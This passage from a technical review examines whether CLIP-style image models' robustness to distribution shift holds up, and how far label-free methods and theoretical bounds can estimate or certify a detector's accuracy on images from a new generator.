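Both studies measured effective robustness with ImageNet as the ID test set for every model. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object that ImageNet is in-distribution only for models trained on it. They compared 36 ImageNet-trained models with 13 models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD set. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly had higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2, so they looked more robust. The researchers then built a second ID test set from held-out YFCC images, labelling each one by matching its caption to a class name. At a given accuracy on this second set, the ImageNet models mostly had higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

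In both plots, the models that look robust were trained on data that doesn't resemble the ID test set. This lowers their ID scores, so the baseline predicts low OOD scores, which they easily exceed.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues propose predicting OOD accuracy from both test sets at once. If acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on the two ID sets, the prediction extends the single-set formula by one term:

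β(acc₁, acc₂) = expit(*w*₁ · logit(acc₁) + *w*₂ · logit(acc₂) + *b*)

effective robustness = acc_ood − β(acc₁, acc₂).

In a three-dimensional plot of the rescaled accuracies, the prediction is a plane. A plot that uses only one ID test set shows the same points from the side, where models with different training data can seem to form separate lines. To fit the plane well, the researchers also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets in various ratios, so that the points covered more of the plane. They then found *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* by ordinary least squares.

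An invented example shows how the reversal happens. Model A scores 70% on ImageNet and 40% on the YFCC test set, model B scores 40% and 70%, and both score 50.5% on the OOD set. B looks more robust when ImageNet is the only reference, because it matches A's OOD accuracy despite scoring 30 points lower on ImageNet, and A looks more robust for the same reason when YFCC is the only reference. With *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5 and *b* = −0.2, the plane predicts expit(0.5 × 0.847 − 0.5 × 0.405 − 0.2), or about 50.5%, for both models, so neither has any effective robustness.

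In the real comparisons, most of CLIP's advantage disappeared in the same way. The effective robustness of YFCC models, averaged over four OOD sets, fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For models trained on 15 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, it fell from 5.96 to 0.00. The fit also improved. In the LAION comparison, R² on ImageNet-R, the collection of renditions, rose from 0.216 with one ID set to 0.982 with two. Adding a term never lowers R² on the models used for fitting, but an increase this large is hard to dismiss as an artefact.

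The researchers also tested models that were not used in the fit. For CLIP models that others had trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. The results varied by test set, though, with the models 7.49 points above the plane on ImageNet-R and about 1.3 points below it on both sketches and household objects.

These results change the explanation of CLIP's accuracy but not the accuracy itself, so a LAION-trained model that recognises more sketches than an ImageNet model is still the better choice for sketches. Accuracy on LAION images is also hard to treat as a neutral control. If LAION contains many renditions, a LAION test set partly measures the skill that the OOD set is meant to test, and fitting the plane may remove the advantage being measured. Shi, Carlini and colleagues assume that the two ID sets are close to each other compared with the OOD set.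 They acknowledge that the OOD sets may no longer be out of distribution for models pretrained on web data.

### Removing the closest matches

Radford and colleagues looked for copies of test images in CLIP's training data. Using a duplicate detector, they found a median overlap of 2.2% across 35 datasets, and leaving out the overlapping images rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest gain from overlap was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. If a model is 70% accurate on the other images, even a perfect score on the overlapping 2.2% would raise its overall accuracy by only about 0.7 points. However, the detector may have missed some copies among the 400 million training pairs, and it was not designed to find images that are merely similar.

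In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) directly measured how similar test images were to training images. They used LAION because CLIP's own training data were unavailable. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine similarity of their features in an existing CLIP model, which reflects both content and style. LAION contained near copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near copies of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION was 69% accurate on sketches with a duplicate in LAION and 35% accurate on those whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38.

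This correlation could have an innocent cause, because a clear, typical sketch is both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match online. The researchers therefore changed the training data and trained new models from scratch:

1. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that.
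3. Add ImageNet's training images to what remains, so that the closest match to each sketch is exactly as close as it is for an ImageNet model.

Removing close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from a set of 200 million LAION training images took out 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.21% to 44.78%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14%, so the close matches accounted for roughly 5 of the 36 points by which the original model exceeded that baseline. Removing close matches to the renditions in ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that dataset by about 3.4 points. The same procedure changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points for ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, a set of household objects.

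The deletion rule is narrow, though, as Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, the rule removes similar sketches of dogs but can leave sketches of cats, cars and teapots. A model might learn what a dog looks like from photographs and what pencil lines look like from the other sketches, and then combine the two. That ability is useful, but it depends on having seen sketches in training.

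In the same study, researchers kept the 100 million LAION images most similar to six ImageNet test sets and discarded the rest. A model trained on this selection roughly matched one trained on 200 million images. A developer who filters web data this way could raise benchmark scores without including any test images, and a search for duplicates would not detect the filtering.

### Removing a whole style

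*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by a team with several of the same members, tested how much the leftover sketches mattered by removing renditions of every kind. It defined natural images as those that keep fine-grained texture, mainly photographs, and renditions as those with flat or simplified textures, such as drawings, paintings and graphics. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, along with 1,000 from each of 12 test sets, and trained classifiers on labelled LAION images to sort the rest. They set thresholds strict enough that 98% of the images assigned to a category in a validation sample belonged there, and left out doubtful images. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

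At least 7.9% of LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet images. LAION's share was still at least 6.4% after the earlier study removed close matches to all six of its test sets. The CLIP model trained on this pruned data was therefore trained on millions of renditions, while the ImageNet model used as the baseline for sketches was trained on very few.

The team then trained CLIP models of the same design on datasets of equal size and tested them on benchmarks from which it had removed images of the wrong style.

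| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them fell by more than half. The last row is the cleanest comparison, because the random selection contains many ambiguous images that LAION-Natural lacks. Swapping in 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The drop in accuracy on renditions was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap.

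Training on photographs did help somewhat. The LAION-Natural model's 17.8% is well above chance, although a few misfiled renditions may have contributed to it. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Some of what the models learned in pretraining seems to carry over to a new style, but much less than CLIP's headline results suggested.

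The experiment doesn't explain CLIP's robustness on photographs. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the LAION-Natural model had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so its advantage there can't come from renditions. The earlier study also found that close matches made almost no difference on these sets. LAION's photographs may cover more viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting than ImageNet's. Testing this would require a classifier for "unusual viewpoint" or "odd background", and these categories have much vaguer boundaries than drawings.

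AI-generated images present a similar problem. Many are photorealistic, so a texture-based classifier would label them as photographs, and excluding them all from an encoder's training data would require a near-perfect detector.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Instead of removing images from the training data, a tester can try to make test images that the web is unlikely to contain. An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, applied blur, noise, weather effects and compression to ImageNet photographs. These were new to models trained on clean pictures, but the web is full of blurred and compressed images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six stranger distortions:

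- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each cut from another photograph of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

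The researchers applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 6.25%. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the best human scores below come from different people.

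| Average accuracy over all strengths | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, largest version | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| OpenAI's CLIP encoder, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 57.8% | 52.6% | 68.2% | 49.8% | 98.6% | 55.4% | 22.4% |
| Best human | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
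| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| Average human | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |

EVA is a vision model that learned by filling in hidden parts of images and then trained on labelled photographs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer in text, so the researchers gave them the list of classes and asked for a one-word answer. Both were more accurate overall than the average person, but less accurate on mosaics and glitched pictures. They date from 2024 and have since been superseded, so their scores are weak evidence about today's systems.

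The modern models did far better than the ResNet-50 on all six distortions. If the distortions were new to these models, this is good evidence of robustness that doesn't depend on having seen similar images. However, the CLIP encoder in the table had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, as had the other web-pretrained encoders reported in detail, so the results don't show how zero-shot CLIP would do. The underlying photographs also came from ImageNet, so only the distortions could have been new.

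The models also seem to have used different cues from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. For example, if a model is right on 70% of images and a person on 60%, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and an observed agreement of 0.68 gives κ ≈ 0.30. The measured values stayed below about 0.45. At the strongest setting, stickers hid about 92% of the object, and the researchers suspect that models which still got the answer right were using the background. This would have worked because the background still matched the right label, which might not be true of images from a different source.

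Li and colleagues present three pieces of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are less like the images in LAION than ImageNet-C's are. They easily found LAION images that resembled ImageNet-C's distortions. Models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. The Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a model's feature space, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

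The accuracy comparison is the weakest of the three, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Any model would fail on a picture with most of its information destroyed, however many similar pictures it had seen. Li and colleagues partly addressed this objection by fine-tuning a model on the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, so the pictures still contained enough information to classify most of them. They also state that models have not encountered these distortions in training, but photo mosaics and glitch art exist online. The three comparisons show at most that LAION-C is less familiar to such models than ImageNet-C.

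### When nobody outside can inspect the training data

Most of these experiments were possible because LAION is public, so researchers could count its sketches, delete them and train again. They can't do this with the training data for GPT-4o, Gemini or OpenAI's original CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues list private training data as a limitation of their method, which needs an in-distribution test set for every training source. When a developer keeps the pretraining data secret, researchers who call a test "out-of-distribution" are assuming that the model hasn't seen data like it.

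The age and fame of a test set are poor guides to whether the assumption holds, and in two cases it took a search of the training data to find out. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST, even though this collection of handwritten digits is among the best-known datasets in machine learning. Zero-shot CLIP was 88% accurate on the digits, worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. A search of LAION found copies of some images from ImageNet-Sketch, although that test set was built to be unlike ImageNet.

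Dates provide firmer evidence, but only that a model was not trained on the exact test images. Radford and colleagues could rule out overlap with ObjectNet because its photographs were newer than CLIP's training data. Similarly, an encoder trained before a generator existed cannot have been trained on that generator's images. It may still have been trained on very similar images from an earlier version of the generator, in which case high accuracy on the new version would be weak evidence about a generator with a different design. Once a benchmark is published, web crawls may also collect its images, and later encoders may then be trained on them.

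A tester without access to the pretraining data can still report the detector's accuracy on images from a named generator, along with the dates of the images and of the encoder. That measurement is valid whether or not the encoder had seen similar images. But anyone who uses it to predict accuracy on a different generator has to assume that the encoder had not.

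## Can accuracy on a new source be estimated without labels?

Suppose a platform has a fixed detector, a labelled set of older images and an unlabelled set of uploads from a new source, and wants to know the detector's accuracy on the uploads. Several methods estimate this, and on many benchmarks their estimates are within two or three percentage points of the true accuracy. But each method assumes something about how the data changed, and a new generator can violate these assumptions.

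### Counting confident answers

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence in an answer is the largest of these. A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Developers can correct this with temperature scaling, which multiplies the network's raw scores by a constant chosen using labelled data, but a model calibrated on one source is rarely calibrated on another.

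Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not take the confidences at face value:

1. Run the model on labelled images from the old source that it was not trained on, and record its accuracy and its confidence in each answer.
2. Find a threshold such that the share of answers with confidence above it equals the accuracy.
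3. Run the model on the new images. The share of answers above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a detector gets eight of ten old images right, and its confidences on the ten are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.70 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.75 matches this accuracy because eight of the confidences exceed it. On ten new images, the confidences are 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79, 0.74, 0.69, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.55. Five exceed 0.75, so ATC estimates 50% accuracy, while the average confidence is 78%.

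The threshold only has to leave as many wrong answers above it as right answers below it, so the two mistakes on the old images need not be the two answers with the lowest confidence. The estimate for the new images is correct if these two counts are also equal there.

Garg and colleagues found that, for an ImageNet model under natural changes of source, ATC's estimates differed from true accuracy by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. For satellite images, the gaps were 2.7 and 12.8 points. ATC was much less accurate when familiar classes had unfamiliar members, as when a model that has learned "dog" from some breeds must recognise others. On four datasets of this kind, its average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, though the other methods did worse. A new generator is a similar case because it adds an unfamiliar kind of image to the class "generated".

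A simplified model with two features helps explain this. One feature always separates the classes, and the other is a spurious clue. If a shift changes only how often the clue is right, ATC's estimate approaches the true accuracy as the sample grows. This works because all the mistakes occur on images where the clue is misleading, and the shift changes only how many such images there are. If the images themselves change, for instance by moving closer to the boundary between the classes, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

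### Using agreement between models

Fitting an accuracy line normally takes labelled images from the new source. Baek and colleagues instead used agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. They compared hundreds of neural networks in pairs. Agreements fell on a line after probit rescaling whenever accuracies did, and the two lines were nearly the same. For satellite images, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement, and the intercepts were −0.163 and −0.121.

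Suppose one pair of detectors agrees on 96% of the old images and 90% of the new ones, and a second pair agrees on 90% of the old and 80% of the new. Applying the probit to these rates gives the points (1.75, 1.28) and (1.28, 0.84), and the line through them has a slope of about 0.94 and an intercept of about −0.36. If a detector has 95% accuracy on the old images, the probit of its accuracy is 1.645. The line gives 0.94 × 1.645 − 0.36 ≈ 1.19, which corresponds to about 88% accuracy on the new images.

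With many pairs instead of two, this is the algorithm ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often the model of interest agrees with the others on the new images. If *a* is the slope, then for any two models *h* and *h′*

½[Φ⁻¹(acc_ood(*h*)) + Φ⁻¹(acc_ood(*h′*))] = Φ⁻¹(agr_ood) + *a* · (½[Φ⁻¹(acc_id(*h*)) + Φ⁻¹(acc_id(*h′*))] − Φ⁻¹(agr_id)).

The tester knows everything on the right-hand side. Each pair of models gives one equation, so with three or more models the tester can solve for all the unknown accuracies by least squares.

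| Change of source | Average error of ALine-D (points) | Average error of ATC (points) | R² of the agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 1.11 | 1.21 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.30 | 1.53 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 4.95 | 12.12 | 0.424 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 | 0.226 |

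The last column shows the method's main advantage. R² for agreement can be computed without labels, and in these tests it was low in the same cases where accuracy did not follow a line. Testers can therefore treat a low value as a warning not to trust the estimate, whereas ATC provides no such warning.

Nobody has fully explained why the agreement line and the accuracy line coincide. They did so for neural networks of very different designs, and for snapshots of one network taken during training. For random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and other older classifiers, the two lines had different slopes and intercepts.

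### Agreement among models built on CLIP

If several developers add a thin layer to the same pretrained encoder, their detectors may make the same mistakes, in which case they will keep agreeing even as accuracy falls. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined this using linear probes on a CLIP model trained on LAION. The researchers varied one thing at a time: the probe's random starting weights, the order of the training images, or which 10% of the images each probe was trained on.

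Only random starting weights made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With a different order or different subsets, the probes agreed nearly as often on the new images as on the old ones. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the average error in estimated accuracy was 14.6% with random starting weights, 37.0% with a different order and 35.9% with different subsets. These errors are relative to the true accuracy, so a 10% error on a true accuracy of 60% is 6 percentage points.

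The researchers then compared methods on shifts where agreement had an R² above 0.95. ALine-S had an average relative error of 2.0% on CIFAR-10.1, 7.3% on satellite images and 8.4% on ImageNet-V2, where ATC's error was lower, at 3.0%. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles such as clip art and product photographs, ALine-S's error was between 10% and 14%, while ATC's ranged from 28% to 84%.

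ALine-S can be far off even when R² is just below the 0.95 cut-off. On CIFAR-100 images distorted by a glass-like blur, R² was 0.93, and ALine-S was off by 63%. The method was also unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, which the researchers tested on a language model. It did work for CLIP probes trained on only ten labelled images per class.

Many detectors are linear probes on an encoder of this kind, so a developer could train a few dozen variants with little compute. The developer would have to stop training early, because logistic regression normally has a single best solution and fully trained probes would end up almost identical wherever they started. The variants would also share the same features, so if the encoder places a new generator's images among real photographs, all the probes will classify them as real, and their near-perfect agreement will suggest that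 they are accurate.

### Two worlds with the same images

Garg and colleagues prove that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a detector calls 900 of 1,000 new images real and the other 100 generated. If all of these answers are right, its accuracy is 100%. If 500 of the 900 came from a new generator, its accuracy is only 50%, even though the images could be the same pixel for pixel in both cases.

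An estimator uses only the old labelled data, the new images and the detector's outputs. These are the same in both worlds, so its estimate must be the same too. An estimate of 100% is wrong by 50 points in the second world. The safest estimate is 75%, which is wrong by 25 points in either world.

Collecting more images does not help. The proof assumes complete knowledge of the old source and of how often every possible image occurs in the new one. Even then, an estimator can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between the new images and their labels. If two relations remain, a classifier can be built to output "real" wherever "generated" is more probable under the first relation than under the second, and "generated" wherever it is less probable. That classifier makes more errors under the first relation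 than under the second. It was built for the proof, so a particular detector might be equally accurate under both relations, but a tester without labels can't know this.

Narrowing down the type of shift may not be enough either, because a method that estimates accuracy correctly under one type can be wrong under another. Suppose images are either smooth or grainy, and a detector calls the smooth ones generated. In the old data, half the images are generated, and 60% of the generated images and 10% of the real ones are smooth, so the detector is 75% accurate. In the new data, half of all images are smooth, up from 35%. If this is label shift, 80% of the new images must be generated, and accuracy has fallen to 66%. If it is covariate shift, a smooth image is as likely to be generated as before, and accuracy has risen to about 77%.

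In object recognition, the second world is often implausible, since photographs that look like dogs rarely show cats. This may be why the estimators do well on so many benchmarks. The second world is much more plausible when the task is detecting generated images, because many developers want their generators' output to look like photographs.

### When a new generator fools a confident detector

A detector might be 95% accurate on old data, half of it generated, and then receive a new batch that is also half generated, but by a new generator. If it labels only 10% of the new batch as generated, with no false alarms and 99% confidence in every answer, it misses 80% of the generated images and its accuracy is 60%. Average confidence would estimate its accuracy at 99%, and ATC would estimate 100% if its threshold is below 0.99. A generator that imitates photographs even better would make the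 detector more confident in its wrong answers, so these estimates would not fall.

Errors this large also occur on ordinary benchmarks. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) report object-recognition shifts for which ATC predicted an error rate of around 10% when the true rate was close to 100%. They noticed that when confidence is badly misleading, the model also tends to predict the classes in the wrong proportions. In the imagined batch, the detector labels 10% of the images as generated when 50% are, so at least 40% of its answers must be wrong, regardless of its confidence.

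Their method, confidence optimal transport, assumes that the new data has the same class proportions as the old data. It assigns labels to the new images in those proportions, choosing the assignment that conflicts least with the model's probabilities. The average conflict is the estimated error. In the example, it must label half the batch as generated, and the detector confidently called most of that half real (40% of the batch). The conflict is 0.99 for each image in that 40% and 0.01 for every other image, so the average is 0.402 and the estimated accuracy is about 60%.

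A variant that adds a threshold, as ATC does, reduced the average estimation error on unfamiliar members of known classes. On the hardest of four datasets, the error fell from 16.6 points with ATC to 10.5 with the variant. But on a collection of online comments whose class proportions did change, the variant was off by 4.7 points and ATC by 2.3.

The assumption about proportions is hard for a platform to accept, because the share of uploads that are generated is often what it wants to find out. A tester who creates the images with the generator knows the share, but can also measure the miss rate directly.

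### An error bound from a second classifier

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) aim for a cautious upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original classifier on old images and disagree with it on new ones. For a two-class detector, this means labeling the old images with the detector's answers and the new images with the opposite answers, then fitting a linear classifier to the combined set.

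The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on new images minus the rate at which they disagree on old ones. If the critic's answers were the true labels, the discrepancy would be exactly the amount by which the detector's error had grown. The bound treats the critic as this bad case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error_new ≤ error_old + discrepancy + √((*n*_old + 4*n*_new) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · *n*_old · *n*_new)),

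where *n*_old and *n*_new are the numbers of held-out images, and the error and discrepancy on the right are measured on those images. Suppose a detector has a 5% error rate on old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old images and 22% of new ones. With 5,000 images in each set and δ = 1%, the last term is 4.8 points. The bound on the new error is 5 + 20 + 4.8 = 29.8%, so accuracy should be at least 70.2%.

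This holds only if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. The argument for this condition is that the critic is trained to make the detector look as bad as possible, while the true labels weren't chosen with that aim. If even this critic can't disagree much with the detector, large errors would require a complicated relation between the model's features and the labels, which Rosenfeld and Garg consider unlikely. They acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the condition is equivalent to the bound itself. A tester therefore can't confirm it without labels and has to rely on how often it has held before.

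The bound was tested on 11 vision datasets with δ = 1%. The table gives results for models trained without domain-adversarial methods, which are designed to make old and new images indistinguishable in feature space.

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true error (points) | Share of tests where true error did not exceed the prediction | Average overestimate of accuracy where it did (points) |
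|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 |
| Bound, critic using all features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Bound, critic using only the model's output scores | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Output-score version without the sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |

ATC and confidence optimal transport gave estimates closer to the true accuracy on average, but they overestimated it in most tests. The bound almost never overestimated accuracy, but it was 15 to 28 points away from the true error on average. For models trained with domain-adversarial methods, the version of the bound that uses output scores was valid in only 75% of tests. Such training removes the differences that a critic must use to disagree on new images alone.

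A new generator could have the same effect. If its images lie in their own region of feature space, the critic can reverse the detector's answers there without changing those on the old images, and the bound becomes suitably pessimistic. If they lie among real photographs, the critic can't reverse the answers on one group without reversing them on the other. The discrepancy then stays small, and the error bound stays low even though the detector misses most of the new images. A critic that uses only output scores is especially limited, because a typical detector has a single score and the critic can do little more than move the threshold. The claim that nobody chose the labels to hurt the classifier is also weaker in detection, since a company can tune its generator against published detectors.

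### Testing for a drop in accuracy

Often a user only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen too far. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn this into a statistical test with two possible results, "suitable" and "inconclusive". The user supplies unlabelled images and chooses a margin, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. The filter works in four steps:

1. On labelled old images set aside for the purpose, compute signals such as the model's highest probability and the entropy of its probabilities.
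2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these signals whether each answer is right.
3. Apply it to a second labelled old set and to the user's images, and average the predicted probabilities of being right in each.
4. Test whether the second average is lower than the first by more than the margin.

The last step is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The filter returns "suitable" only if the test rejects the hypothesis that accuracy has dropped by more than the margin. Suppose the predicted probabilities average 95% on the old images and 93% on the new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each set, and the margin is 5 points. With 1,000 images in each set, the upper 95% limit on the drop is about 2.7 points, so the result is "suitable". With only 50, the limit is about 5.3 points, so the result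 is "inconclusive".

Pouget and colleagues ran about 29,000 experiments on satellite images, online comments and microscope images of cells. On the satellite images, the filter detected every accuracy drop of more than 3 points.

The significance level controls only the error from a limited sample. The logistic regression must also be calibrated on the new source, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about the shift. One workable assumption is that the new data are a subgroup of the old, such as loan applicants with short credit histories who were rare in the training data. The developer can then calibrate the regression separately on many subgroups in advance. This assumption fails for images from a new generator, which are not a subgroup of images from earlier ones. When it fails, the researchers propose ongoing quality checks and an adjusted margin.

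The imagined detector misses 80% of a new generator's images with 99% confidence, so its signals would look excellent and the filter would return "suitable". A larger sample would only strengthen that result. An "inconclusive" result on a large sample is more useful because it suggests that the images have changed in some way and that someone should label a few hundred of them.

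## What can be proved about accuracy after a distribution shift?

Several families of theorems are meant to certify accuracy rather than estimate it, but each requires the new source to be related to the old one in a particular way. A future generator might not meet that condition, and in most cases nobody could check without labelled images from it.

### The total variation bound

The simplest guarantee uses total variation (TV) distance, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two sources. "The detector gives this image the wrong label" is an event, and its probability is the error rate, so the error rates on two sources can't differ by more than the distance:

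error_new ≤ error_old + TV(old, new).

This holds for any detector. It needs only the error on the old source and the distance between the two sources of labelled images.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) splits the shift into a change in the images and a change in the rule that labels them. It proves that the error after the shift is at most the error before it plus a term for each change. The paper measures the change in the images with a "variation divergence", which is twice the total variation distance. The bound also holds with the total variation distance itself, which *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of university slides, uses instead.

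The calculation is simpler for a new generator because every image it produces has the label "generated". A detector's detection rate, the share of generated images it catches, can fall by at most the distance between the old generator's images and the new one's.

To find out how large that distance is, a tester can train a second classifier, a separator, to tell the two generators apart. Let *A* be the set of images that the separator calls "new". Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on new images and its accuracy on old ones:

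½ · [P_new(*A*) + 1 − P_old(*A*)] = ½ · [1 + P_new(*A*) − P_old(*A*)].

The difference P_new(*A*) − P_old(*A*) is at most the total variation distance, and the best possible separator reaches it. Therefore

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV)/2.

If a separator can tell the old generator's images from the new one's with 95% balanced accuracy, the total variation distance between them is at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. A detector that catches 95% of the old generator's images then has a guaranteed detection rate of at most 5% on the new one. With a separator at 97.5%, the guaranteed rate would be zero. Including real photographs doesn't help. If half of all images are real and only the generated half changes, the distance between the old and new mixtures is half as large, or at least 0.45, so an overall accuracy of 95% on the old mixture guarantees at most 50% on the new one, which is chance level.

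A large distance doesn't show that the detector will fail. The separator might rely on differences in image size or colour that the detector ignores. The bound can't take this into account because it applies to every possible detector, including one that depends entirely on whatever changed.

A separator also gives only a lower limit on the distance, because a better separator might succeed where it fails to distinguish the generators. Ben-David and colleagues note that, without assumptions about the distributions, nobody can estimate this distance accurately from a finite sample. Images from a new generator can therefore show that the guarantee is worthless, but not that it is strong.

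### Comparing only what the detectors can see

Total variation counts every difference between two sources, although a linear probe can respond to very few of them. Ben-David and colleagues replace it with a distance that depends on the class of detectors the developer is choosing from. Take any two detectors in the class and measure how often they disagree on old images and how often on new ones. Let *D* be the largest change in that rate over all pairs. Then, for every detector *h* in the class,

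error_new(*h*) ≤ error_old(*h*) + *D* + λ.

The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single detector in the class can have on the two sources, adding its error on old images to its error on new ones. If *h*\* is the detector that achieves this minimum, the proof takes three steps:

1. On new images, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so error_new(*h*) is at most error_new(*h*\*) plus their disagreement rate on new images.
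2. That disagreement rate is at most *D* higher than their disagreement rate on old images.
3. On old images, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most error_old(*h*) + error_old(*h*\*).

Adding these gives the bound, because the two errors of *h*\* sum to λ. With an old error of 5%, *D* = 10% and λ = 2%, the new error is at most 17%.

The distance *D* can be estimated without labels, and the theorem includes a correction for estimating it from a sample. This correction is large for the classes used in practice. It depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is 769 for a linear probe on 768 features. With a million unlabelled images from each source and 95% confidence, the correction is about 60 percentage points. Reducing it to 7 takes 100 million images from each source. Finding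 the pair of detectors with the largest change is also computationally intractable for most classes, and an incomplete search makes *D*, and therefore the bound, too small.

The more serious difficulty is λ, which includes an error rate on new images and so depends on labels the tester doesn't have. For a future generator, the tester has to assume that at least one detector in the class would work on both old and new images. A good encoder makes this more plausible for linear probes, but unlabelled images can't confirm it. With labelled images, the tester could measure the detector's accuracy directly. Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy replaces λ with the assumption that a trained critic is at least as unfavourable to the detector as the true labels are.

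*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can do without these terms. One of its constructions can be adapted to a detector that puts a threshold on a single number and calls everything below it generated. In the adapted version, 1,000 new images, all generated, alternate along a line with 1,000 old images, all real, starting with a new one. Any interval of the line contains nearly equal shares of both, so *D* is 0.001. A threshold to the left of every old image makes no errors on the old images but misses at least 999 of the 1,000 new ones, and λ is 0.999.

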